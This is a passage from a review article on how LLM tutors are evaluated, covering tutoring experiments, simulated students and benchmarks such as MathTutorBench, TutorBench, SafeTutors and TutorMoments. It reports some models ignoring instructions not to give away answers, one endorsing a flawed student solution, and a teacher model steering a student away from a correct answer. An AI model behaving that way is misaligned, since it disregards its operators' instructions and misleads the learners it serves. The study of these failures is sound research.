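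Gemini's feedback also tended to identify what the student had got right. In another legal question, a wife plans to kill her husband and insures his life, then changes her mind. The student first answered that buying the insurance made her guilty of attempted murder. Gemini asked whether the purchase was by itself a substantial step towards murder, and the student changed its answer at once. Gemini then confirmed that specific point before moving on to the rest of the wife's plan. The opening question was a strong hint, because the student could tell from it exactly which part of its reasoning to doubt.

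Human judges partly supported GPT-4o's grades. Seven educators and one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of conversations without knowing which models were the teachers, and their majority preference matched GPT-4o's choice in 39. They gave the successful teachers an average of 7.38 out of 10 and the unsuccessful ones 6.41. The judges were told to focus on the teachers' questions and could skim the student's replies, so they may have missed some of the problems in the next example.

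### What the student may have learned

Shi and colleagues present one of Llama 3.1 70B's maths conversations as an example of good scaffolding. In the problem, Daniel earns 6.5% commission on his sales and receives $275.08, and the student must work out his total sales. The student divided 275.08 by 0.065, got $4,230 and chose that option. The exact result is $4,232, so $4,230 was the closest option. The official answer is $4,243, which appears to be a mistake in the test.

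The teacher first asked why the student had divided, and the student explained this well. The teacher then said the answer had been wrong and suggested rounding errors. The student mentioned that $4,243 was also an option, which the design had deliberately hidden from the teacher. Two rounds later the teacher asked about a sale of $4,242.50, and the student wrongly agreed that 6.5% of this is $275.08. The teacher praised the "strong case" for $4,243. The student chose it on the second test, and the study recorded a full learning gain.

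So the student used a correct method but then gave up its result for a worse answer, under pressure from a teacher who knew only that the first answer had been marked wrong. One faulty question does not invalidate all 1,498, but it shows how scores can rise without any teaching, because a student who learns that its first answer was wrong can try another option.

Elimination could explain the GPQA Diamond result. The student began with 105 wrong answers, and with the best teacher it corrected about 34 of them, or 32%. GPQA questions have four options, so a student who knew its first choice was wrong and guessed among the other three would correct 33%. Elimination could not easily explain the MMLU-Pro result, where the student corrected about 166 of its 678 wrong answers with the best teacher, or 24%. Guessing among nine remaining options would correct 11%. A student with a sensible second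 choice would do better than one guessing at random, but some of the gain probably came from the conversations themselves.

Even that part may have little to do with teaching. Language models often do better when they reason for longer, and five rounds of questions made this student write five more passages of reasoning. Shi and colleagues report no condition in which the student reconsidered a question for five rounds without a teacher. Such a condition would not change the teachers' ranking, but it would show how much of the 11-point gain with the best teacher came from that teacher.

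The student's parameters also stayed the same throughout. In the study, learning means giving a better answer to the same question while the student can reread the lesson. Psychologists call this performance rather than learning, and the study did not test transfer or memory.

EducationQ is also poorly suited to detecting answer-giving. The teacher models could not see the answer options and were instructed not to reveal the answer, and the human judges found no case of a teacher stating it directly. These restrictions were sensible, because without them the teacher that gave away the most might have scored best. But they also mean that a very capable model could still have ranked well even if, in ordinary use, it tutors badly by solving everything for the student.

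### When the tutor should say nothing

Every teacher in EducationQ had to ask five questions, even when the student had been right from the start. One harm from this rule was the nine correct answers that became wrong on GPQA Diamond. In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) argue that tutors in general intervene too quickly, because developers train them to reply to every message without first deciding whether the student needs help.

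In one example, a student has to work out the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a manuscript, and first answers $270, which is correct. The tutor, SocraticLM, which its developers trained to teach by asking questions, replies that the student seems to have left out the tax. The student changes the answer to $250. The student gets back to $270 only after several more exchanges, and the tutor then says there may still be a mistake.

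To measure whether an intervention is worth making, Pal and colleagues define its Intervention Value. Suppose x is the current state of the conversation, a is something the tutor might do, and a₀ is simply accepting the student's answer and moving on. Then

IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀)

where μ is the progress one can expect the student to make in the next reply. A positive value means the intervention helps more than moving on would, zero means it makes no difference, and a negative value means it does harm. Progress runs from 0 to 1, so the value must lie between −1 and 1.

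Researchers can run a conversation with a simulated student forward several times from the same point. These runs are called rollouts. Half might follow a hint and half a plain acknowledgement, so researchers can compare what happens with and without the hint. Nobody can observe both outcomes with a real student. Another model judges each reply as helpful progress (1), partial progress (0.5) or no progress (0), and the researchers average the scores.

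Suppose a student calculates that 12 trees with 5 apples each give 70 apples. The tutor asks the student to check the multiplication, and four simulated replies score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.625. If the tutor only acknowledges the answer instead, four simulated replies score 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.125. The estimated value of the intervention is the difference between the averages, 0.5. These scores are invented to show the calculation. If the student had written 60, asking for a check would probably have a value close to zero.

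The researchers applied this test to interventions that GPT-5 recommended in thousands of maths tutoring situations. GPT-5 could choose from five interventions: correcting arithmetic, giving a conceptual hint, answering a question, asking for a justification or returning to the current step. Nearly half of the interventions it chose had a value of zero or less, so the simulated student would have done at least as well if the tutor had accepted the student's answer and moved on.

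The proposed cause is that the annotators who label the training examples can see the correct answer. They notice every departure from it, so stepping in always looks justified. The tutor learns to step in just as confidently, but in use it may have to judge the student's work without the solution. Pal and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. It is a plausible source of over-scaffolding, and it would affect large models as well as small ones.

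Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence of unnecessary help. As they predicted, interventions labelled within full tutoring dialogues had lower value than those labelled for isolated steps, on both easier and harder problems. But GPT-5 saw the correct answer for both the dialogues and the isolated steps, so the comparison did not test whether seeing it made a difference. A direct test would have the same annotator label the same situations with and without the solution.

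Measuring only the student's next reply can also undervalue some good teaching. A diagnostic question such as "how do you know?" may expose a wrong rule without producing visible progress in that reply. Intervention Value doesn't count information that helps only later, so the true share of useless interventions could be lower than half.

Pal and colleagues then used the values to train a tutor. A 7-billion-parameter model, the policy, chooses among the six actions before a second model writes any reply. During training, examples of accepting an answer had a weight of 1, and each example of an intervention was weighted by its value, or by zero if the value was negative. As in preference training, a KL term penalized the policy for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the most successful version, the tutor intervenes only if the policy rates some intervention as at least e^0.25, or about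 1.28, times as likely to be right as accepting.

The researchers tested the system in sessions where a simulated student with 1.5 billion parameters tried an easy, a standard and a hard problem within a total of 20 turns. They compared it with SocraticLM and three other tutors. The first was only instructed to teach by asking questions, the second was further trained on MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues, and the third followed an explicit teaching strategy based on a system called StratL.

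| Tutor | Solved all three problems | Average turns used | Intervened when the student was right | Accepted a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ask questions | 21.6% | 18.0 | 88.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on MathDial | 8.0% | 19.2 | 90.4% | 0.8% |
| Strategy based on StratL | 44.0% | 15.1 | 76.8% | 27.2% |
| SocraticLM | 37.6% | 14.9 | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| DICE | 56.4% | 11.9 | 2.8% | 0.0% |

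DICE solved more problems with less help. Part of this success came from a safeguard in which another model checks the student's work before the policy accepts it. Without that check, DICE accepted wrong final answers in 29.1% of sessions, though it still solved all three problems in 52.0%. In a separate test on single problems, which did not include the check, DICE accepted incorrect work at rates of 34% to 39%, so learning to speak less had not by itself taught it to recognize when the student was right.

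Both the checking model and the tutor policy see the reference answer. This undercuts the researchers' initial explanation, because the tutor isn't learning to decide without the solution. The setup is practical for a product with its own bank of problems, but a student who brings in homework from elsewhere would not have an answer key.

The low rate of unnecessary intervention should also be interpreted cautiously. Pal and colleagues count any intervention as unnecessary if the student's latest answer is correct, including a request for justification. By that definition, a tutor who asks the student to explain why 4.7 is larger than 4.08 has made an error. A tutor with a perfect score could never push for rigor, which means asking a student to think harder when they are ready, for example by justifying a correct answer.

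The study suggests that the right training matters more than size, at least among small models. Without special training, the 7-billion-parameter policy model chose the same action as GPT-5 15% of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family did so 9% of the time. After training, the larger model reached 85% and the smaller one 79%.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

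Both studies depend on a language model reacting to teaching roughly as a person would. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested something close to this with about 1,900 real online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems. They gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared this with the student's real message.

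The simplest method was to tell GPT-4.1 to behave like a student. The researchers also tried GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, and small Llama models that they trained on the real conversations. In another test, they gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, which an ordinary simulation would not have. The table shows how often the simulated messages matched the real ones.

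| Simulated student | Same type of message | Right or wrong when the real student was | Same error, when the real student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real conversations | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the conversation | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |

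The last column matters most for tutoring, and every method did badly on it. Even with a summary of the student's behaviour, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one error in five. Some failure is inevitable, because nobody could predict exactly what a child will type next, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know how high a perfect simulation would score. But the prompted models also got students' general behaviour wrong. They answered correctly and asked for information too often, and too rarely just acknowledged the tutor or went off topic.

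Here the models answer too competently for the students they are playing. GPT-4.1 scores fairly well in the middle column mainly because the real students were usually right, so a simulation that is nearly always right will often match them. Li and colleagues saw the same problem when they told models to answer like weak students. A tutor who practises on such a simulated student sees few of the mistakes that make tutoring hard.

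A related problem is false confusion, in which a capable model only acts as if it doesn't understand. Almost any hint can end the act, and the tutor then gets credit for teaching something the student already knew. Adak and colleagues list this among five hazards of simulated students, and point out that each one makes the tutor look better than it is. Another is circularity, in which the model that judges the tutor shares preferences with the model that plays the student.

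False confusion is less of a problem in EducationQ and DICE than in many studies, because their simulated students made real mistakes instead of pretending to. Llama 3.1 70B, the student in EducationQ, got more than half of its questions wrong, and the small student model in DICE could solve only about 21% of its problems alone. But a model that fails a graduate chemistry question may have little in common with an eleven-year-old who thinks longer decimals are larger.

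The way simulated students talk could also distort a comparison between tutors. In the real conversations, students wrote about four words per message. When a tutor told one student that they could now enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini, simulating the student, wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option. The simulated student in EducationQ averaged 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, more than three times as many as its teachers. Open questions such as "can you explain why?" are bound to look good with a student who answers each one at length, but a smaller, more specific question may work better with a student who types "idk".

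Training on real conversations made the simulated messages more natural but too short, averaging just over two words. It also failed to capture how much students differ. Some real students wrote at length and some sounded helpless throughout, while each model wrote in much the same way for everyone. According to Adak and colleagues, teachers in a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues also found simulated students unrealistic in their attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency.

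Simulated students may be least realistic in how quickly they learn. A simulated student can read every earlier message, so it can use a correction immediately and keep using it until the conversation ends. The simulated student in the attempted murder question changed its answer after one message, but many of the Melbourne students who misjudged decimals were still following the same wrong rule months later. Scarlatos and colleagues estimated how much each message changed the likely state of a student's knowledge, and the trained models again came closer to real students than the prompted ones did.

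These weaknesses also matter outside the two studies, since Ai2's *TutorMoments* uses a simulated student and some developers train tutors by rewarding them for success with one. Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should check that a simulation suits its intended use. A simulation that ranks questions by difficulty quite well could still be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

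Simulated students are useful for comparing tutors only if they react to different kinds of help as real students do. Scarlatos and colleagues could examine only replies to what the human tutor had said, so their results do not show how the same child would have responded to a different hint. Intervention Value depends on the difference between those responses. To test this with real students, researchers would have to randomly assign similar students to receive either a hint or an acknowledgement at the same point in a problem.

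## Benchmarks that grade tutoring replies

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of simulated students by leaving out the student's reaction. They take a conversation that ends with a student's mistake, have several models write the tutor's next message, and grade each message as teaching. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test items plus a way of scoring them. The comparison is fair in that every model replies to the same student, but a high grade only means that the reply looked like good teaching to a human or automated grader.

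### How a reply gets its grade

The simplest way to grade tutoring replies is to have people mark them. In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark, MRBench, from 192 maths conversations. Four trained annotators marked each reply on eight points, including whether the tutor recognised the mistake, located it, gave correct guidance, made the next step clear and avoided revealing the answer. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but did not need teaching experience.

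People would have to grade every new model afresh, so most later benchmarks use another language model as the judge. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tried to make the judge's job easier by giving it very specific things to check. Experts wrote 15,220 pass-or-fail criteria for 1,490 examples in six science and maths subjects, with between 3 and 39 criteria per example. An important criterion has a weight of 5 and a minor one has a weight of 1. A serious fault, such as giving away the answer when the student needed a hint, can have a weight of −5. The score is

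total weight of the criteria that apply to the reply / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for the student comparing 0.35 with 0.4 gives 5 points for drawing attention to the tenths and 1 point for an encouraging tone, and subtracts 5 points for stating which number is larger. A friendly hint about tenths scores 6/6. If the tutor adds "so 0.4 is larger", the score drops to 1/6.

*MathTutorBench* uses a reward model instead. The researchers started with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and showed it pairs of replies to the same student. They labelled a reply as better if it met more of their teaching criteria, for instance by probing the student's understanding, and as worse if it contained part of the solution. Training then minimised

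loss = −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

where r is the score the model gives a reply and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With the margin m set to zero, σ of the gap between the scores is the Bradley–Terry probability from ordinary preference training. A positive m makes the model separate the two replies more widely.

The researchers tested the reward model on 482 pairs in which an expert had rewritten a novice tutor's real reply. The novices tended to correct the mistake outright, while the experts more often gave a hint or asked about the doubtful step. The reward model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time, compared with 60% for a version trained only on artificial dialogues made from worked solutions. A tutor model's score on the benchmark is its win rate, which is how often the reward model scores its reply above a human teacher's reply to the same student.

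### How reliable the automatic judges are

The first automatic judges of tutoring were poor. Maurya and colleagues tried two small models, including one trained specifically for evaluation, and most of their marks correlated negatively with the human marks. *MathTutorBench* tested several language models that had instructions for judging tutors but no training on tutoring examples, and they picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 516 of 550 pairs, or 93.8%. Those pairs came from the data used to train the *MathTutorBench* reward model, so the figure isn't directly comparable with that model's 84% on the expert and novice pairs.

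Perfect agreement between a model judge and human experts is unrealistic, because people also disagree with each other about teaching. For *TutorBench*, human experts' average agreement with each other was 0.75, and the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with them at 0.78. Model judges may be better at assessing tone than substance. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, the rank correlation between a model's marks and those of experienced maths tutors was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was.

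Some errors by automated judges would hide bad tutoring. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) describes a conversation in which the tutor asked a probing question and then answered it. The automated judge gave credit for scaffolding, but the human annotator did not. In *CSTutorBench*, Lane and Kageler (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter judge gave one tutor model's replies 91–96%, while a human rater gave the same replies 61%.

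A judge that is equally generous to every model would still rank them correctly. *Elmes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was lenient as a judge and Claude Sonnet 4 was strict, but the order of the models stayed much the same. The rankings in these benchmarks are therefore more believable than the percentage scores.

### Solving problems and teaching them

*MathTutorBench* reports how well each model solves maths problems and how well it teaches. In one condition in the table, the researchers gave models detailed teaching instructions instead of a short request to be useful and caring.

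| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, short conversations | Win rate, longer conversations | Win rate, short conversations with teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google's tutoring model) | 94% | 64% | 66% | 68% |
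| ScienceTutor 7B | 62% | 37% | 38% | 48% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The researchers conclude that subject expertise and teaching skill trade off against each other. Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math, which solved 88% of the problems but almost never beat the human teacher. Training that model to become SocraticLM raised its win rate to 39% but lowered the share of problems it solved to 73%.

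Across all eight models, though, the trade-off disappears. The rank correlation between problems solved and win rate is about 0.18 for short conversations and 0.56 for longer ones, whereas a trade-off would make it negative. LearnLM solved the most problems and also tied for the best win rate in short conversations. Eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the table suggests that solving skill is a poor predictor of teaching skill, not that it makes teaching worse.

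The benchmark KMP-Bench makes it easier to separate specialisation from size. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, cut off maths dialogues just before a tutor's message and told each model which teaching principle to follow, such as questioning, explanation or practice. A judge compared the model's message with the original one. The researchers tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, each in a general version and a version specialised for maths:

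| Model | Solving score | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 83.2 | 30.8 |

Specialising in maths improved solving by at most 5 points and lowered the teaching score by about 30. Larger models did better on both. The narrow training therefore seems to have caused the drop in teaching, perhaps because it taught the models to write out solutions regardless of what the student had said.

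Ten models have scores for both solving and teaching in KMP-Bench, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.3. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best solver of the ten, with 91.2, and Llama 3.1 8B was the worst, with 50.1, yet both scored 41.1 for teaching. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the judge, so it evidently did not favor itself much. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on about 90% of criteria in a sample of 300 replies. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong general models, had the best teaching scores, with 73.1 and 72.5.

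SocraticLM scores far higher than Qwen2.5-Math 7B for teaching on MathTutorBench, but slightly lower on KMP-Bench, 18.5 against 23.6. KMP-Bench also tests explaining, demonstrating and setting practice, and a model trained mainly to ask questions may be bad at those.

Specialisation had a similar effect in a programming benchmark. Lane and Kageler wrote 17 questions that middle-school students might ask while programming a virtual underwater robot with drag-and-drop blocks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies of 11 models, and a person reviewed its marks. Two general Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba specialised for writing code, scored 52%. About half of the gap comes from two of the eight criteria, conciseness and formatting, on which Qwen3-Coder scored 0% and 18%. Its replies were long and suited a software developer better than a twelve-year-old. But it was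 also less accurate about the blocks and gave away more solutions.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, kept completing the next step for the student, even though the instructions told every model not to give away answers. On the eight questions that tested this, it earned 6% of the points for giving a hint instead of a solution. Lane and Kageler suspect that training for helpfulness caused this, which fits how preference training works, but they did not test the explanation.

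Good tutors also have to stand by correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses, including cases where a student disputed correct work. Some models almost never rejected correct work on problems they had solved, while others often did, and a model's accuracy at solving problems only partly predicted how often it made this mistake.

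### Newer models on the same tests

When *TutorBench* came out in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 55.3%. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, scored 36.1%. Scores were low partly because *TutorBench* kept only examples on which at least three of five strong models scored below 50%. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves, and the more capable models broadly did better.

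That pattern has since become less clear. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page now has a model called Muse Spark first, with 68.6%, a long way ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Later Gemini and GPT models mostly failed to improve on the launch scores:

| Series | Scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 55.7%, 53.7%, 53.0% |
| GPT-5, 5.1 (thinking), 5.2 | 55.3%, 54.1%, 53.5% |
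| Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 (all thinking) | 49.7%, 50.8%, 51.2%, 53.7% |

Each score is uncertain by about one point, so most of the changes from one model to the next are too small to tell us much. Still, two of the three companies released several more models with no sign of better tutoring on this test.

More recent results on *MathTutorBench* are even harder to explain by general capability. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports win rates in short conversations of 6% for GPT-5.4, 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for Claude Opus 5, although all three can easily solve school maths problems. Some of the gap may be an artefact, however. *Sherpa* (2026) points out that the benchmark's original software can cut off a reply at a paragraph break or heading, which would particularly lower the scores of models that write long, structured replies. It is unclear whether this affected the *OmniEdu* scores.

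### Comparing models with expert tutors

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, reached a conclusion much more favourable to large models. They studied 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 conversations. Seven models and an expert tutor replied in every conversation, and a novice tutor replied in 76 of them. Human annotators had marked each reply from 0 to 2 on four qualities: recognising the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. The researchers added up each reply's marks and compared the total with those of the other replies to the same student, so no tutor benefited from easier conversations.

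Experts did clearly better than average and novices clearly worse. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and the best came close to the experts. Phi-3, the smallest model, did about as badly as the novices. Size did not explain all the differences, since Mistral 7B did consistently well and Google's much better-known Gemini was uneven.

The study builds on MRBench's data and covers the same seven models, so it does not independently confirm the MRBench results. Maurya and colleagues' figures show where the models' high marks come from. The table gives the percentage of replies that fully met each standard.

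| Tutor | Recognised the mistake | Located it | Gave correct guidance | Made the next step clear | Did not reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 76% | 63% | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 84% | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 76% | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 73% | 64% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 59% | 61% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 55% | 45% | 43% | 74% |
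| Gemini | 63% | 40% | 38% | 43% | 68% |
| Phi-3 | 29% | 26% | 18% | 12% | 74% |
| Novice (60 conversations) | 43% | 17% | 12% | 2% | 80% |

Llama 3.1 405B beat the experts on three of the four qualities that Abdulsalam and Aroyehun counted, and nearly matched them on the fourth. It beat the 8-billion-parameter version on all four, by 14 to 32 points. This is good evidence that a larger model can be better at working out what a student got wrong and saying something useful about it.

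Abdulsalam and Aroyehun then examined which features highly rated replies tended to have. They trained a classifier on classroom transcripts to detect three teaching moves, and ran a regression that compared replies within the same conversation. Each coefficient below is the change in rated quality associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature.

| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
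|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 0.65 |
| Pressing for accuracy, such as asking the student to recheck a step | 0.59 |
| Restating what the student said | 0.35 |
| Pressing for reasoning, such as asking why the student added | 0.21 |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| Agentic language, which expresses intention and control | −0.69 |

Length and readability made no detectable difference. The reply that scored highest for agentic language congratulates the student and adds "let's tackle the next challenge together!" but ignores the mistake completely. The low ratings for agentic language may therefore be a reaction to empty encouragement, not to a confident tone. The coefficient for pressing for accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because the classifier was worst at detecting that move. It scored 0.61 against human labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

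The models pressed students for accuracy and reasoning less than the experts did, and their replies were longer, more polite, more varied in vocabulary and harder to read. Both kinds of pressing were associated with high ratings, but the best models still got near-expert ratings, probably because they recognised and located mistakes more reliably. The prompt also helped them, since the example in the paper limits the tutor to one sentence, which leaves little room for a full worked solution.

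### Size within a family

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing models across families. Within one family and generation, the larger model usually does better:

| Family | Benchmark | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MathTutorBench, short conversations | 61% (8 billion parameters) | 63% (70 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | CSTutorBench | 50% (4 billion) | 69% (27 billion) |
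| Gemma 4 | CSTutorBench | 72% (4 billion) | 89% (31 billion) |
| gpt-oss | TutorBench, examples without images | 49% (20 billion) | 56% (120 billion) |

The larger model also did better in both Qwen pairs in KMP-Bench. The advantage ranges widely, from 2 to 19 points. But Llama 3.2 3B had a slightly higher win rate than Llama 3.1 8B in *MathTutorBench*, and Llama 3.1 70B taught better than the 405B version in EducationQ.

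Across the 11 models from six families in *CSTutorBench*, the rank correlation between parameter count and total score is only about 0.46. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 outscored the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. A school choosing a model to run on its own computers would do better to test a few than to buy the largest it can afford.

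### Longer conversations

*MathTutorBench* found that most models did worse in longer conversations. Llama 3.1 70B's win rate, for example, fell from 63% to 49% when the conversation so far averaged about six turns instead of three. The paper suggests that simple questioning works early on but that students later need something else. Only LearnLM and ScienceTutor held steady, and ScienceTutor's win rate was low at both lengths.

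In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested tutors in longer conversations and under more pressure. They defined 11 kinds of harm, such as doing the student's thinking, encouraging dependence and giving false information. They wrote student messages in maths, physics and chemistry designed to tempt a tutor into each one. Some tests were single messages, and others conversations of five to eight turns in which the student's requests escalated. Three language models voted on whether the tutor's behaviour was harmful.

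The paper concludes that size does not reliably help. It says that for single messages the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a lower harm rate than the 7-billion-parameter version in 17 of 33 combinations of subject and harm, but its own results table shows 22. Averaging the 33 harm rates for each model gives a clearer view:

| Model | Average harm rate, single messages | Average harm rate, conversations |
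|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 76% |

For single messages, larger Qwen models were slightly better. In conversations, the largest model beat the smallest in 32 of the 33 combinations and tied in the other, so size made some difference. But the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one in 30 of the 33. Something other than size must have changed between those two, and the paper does not identify it.

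Benchmarks that grade only one reply can give a misleading picture of how a model tutors over a conversation. GPT-5 mini was by far the least harmful of these models on single messages but worse than two of the Qwen models in conversations. Across models, false information fell from about 61% on single messages to 12% in conversations, but harm to the student's relationship with the tutor, including excessive trust and dependence, rose from about 18% to 78%. The students in the conversations also pushed harder, so the study cannot separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more persistent student. And because Hazra and colleagues wrote every message to provoke a failure, ordinary students should see much lower rates.

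### When a rubric penalises the answer

*SafeTutors* gives the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x = 2. It treats a reply as unsafe if the tutor says that x = 5 and shows the working, and as safe if the tutor suggests substituting 2 into the equation. That seems right for a first attempt, but less obviously so for a student who has already substituted three wrong values and is about to give up.

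A capable model that explains everything will score well or badly depending on the rubric. The *MathTutorBench* reward model learned to give higher scores to replies that withhold the solution, whatever the student has tried. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's quality score doesn't count whether the tutor revealed the answer. GPT-4 located mistakes as well as Llama 3.1 405B did but revealed the answer in 47% of its replies, so it looks like a strong tutor on Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's measure and a weak one on *MathTutorBench*'s.

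Rubrics can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by giving a tutor a lower score for holding back. Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to guide students through a problem, and it scored 46.9%, well below ordinary GPT-5. Study mode often gave one step and then stopped with a question. The experts had based their criteria on a complete model reply, so a partial reply failed to meet many of them. Partial replies were not the only reason for the low score, since study mode also told one student that a flawed solution was solid.

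A single score can hide differences between tutoring skills. When *TutorBench* came out, Claude models were the best at giving hints but trailed in the overall ranking. In KMP-Bench, a later version of LearnLM scored 77 for challenging students but 25 for demonstrating a method. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (Barlog, Craig and Peng, 2026) combined six sub-scores into one index, on which its four tutors scored between 0.56 and 0.64, with no clear division between open and closed models.

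A few of the benchmarks allow for cases where telling is better. CSTutorBench accepts a direct explanation on its two conceptual questions, and KMP-Bench sometimes calls for one. But these benchmarks fix the kind of help for each item in advance, whereas a tutor has to judge it from what the student has just done.

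## Replays of real tutoring sessions

A student who has been stuck for several minutes may need an explanation, while one who has just got five answers right may need a harder problem. Benchmarks that grade both situations by one rule, such as rewarding any reply that withholds the answer, cannot measure whether a tutor notices the difference. Zhang, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to test this directly in *When Help is Unhelpful*. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, stops transcripts of real tutoring sessions at points that experienced teachers picked and has a language model take over as the tutor.

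### Too much help and too little challenge

Older research on human tutors suggests that timing matters. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites studies which found that students learn mostly at impasses, when they can't see the next step, and that a tutor's explanation works best after the student has got stuck. Confusion can help a student who resolves it, but does harm if it turns into frustration or boredom. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* adds that a frustrated student may try to get round the tutor. So it is a bad rule never to give the answer to a student who has struggled long enough, or always to scaffold one who could manage alone.

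Zhang and colleagues therefore look for two opposite mistakes: giving more help than the situation requires (over-scaffolding) and missing a chance to push for rigor. A tutor can push by asking the student to explain a correct answer, use an idea in a new context, try a harder problem or work without support. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses similar labels for tutors' messages, "scaffold after struggle" and "push for rigor".

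Asking questions does not guarantee either kind of success. TutorMoments counts a string of leading questions as scaffolding, because the tutor has already decided the steps. In one session, a student started a new problem and said they didn't need help, but the tutor walked them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher who reviewed the session called this over-scaffolding and said the tutor had also lost the chance to see what the student understood or misunderstood.

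### Choosing the moments

The transcripts come from an American programme that tutors children one-to-one online. Most of the students attend Title I schools, which get federal money because many of their students come from low-income families. The tutors were trained volunteers or college students. Zhang and colleagues released 462 transcripts, almost all of maths sessions, with 198 students in Grades 2 to 7. An average session lasted 54 minutes and had 384 turns.

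The researchers recruited 27 teachers through their own contacts. All had taught for at least three years, and about half for more than ten. The teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor had made or missed a choice between supporting the student and pushing for rigor. For each moment, between three and four teachers on average described the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. They also chose a cut point, where the transcript gave enough context for a model to take over.

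The teachers often considered more than whether the student's last answer was correct. One thought a student who had answered correctly still needed scaffolding because the student's reasoning was confused. Another thought it was time to push for rigor because the student had just had help with a similar problem and could now try one with less help.

By majority vote, 738 moments called for scaffolding and 260 for rigor. The other 538 were in neither group, in some cases because the vote was tied. The benchmark uses all 260 rigor moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding moments, 520 in total.

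Teachers often disagreed, even about moments that might look clear. When more than one teacher judged whether a moment suited scaffolding, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigor. The researchers suspect that some teachers were thinking of different points in the same episode. A tutor that does what one of three teachers wanted gets no credit if the other two disagreed, so even an excellent tutor might score well below 100%.

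The selection also makes TutorMoments easier than real tutoring in one respect. A teacher has already found the moment when a decision is due, so the model only has to respond to it, whereas a real tutor must first notice it somewhere in an hour of conversation.

### Replaying a session

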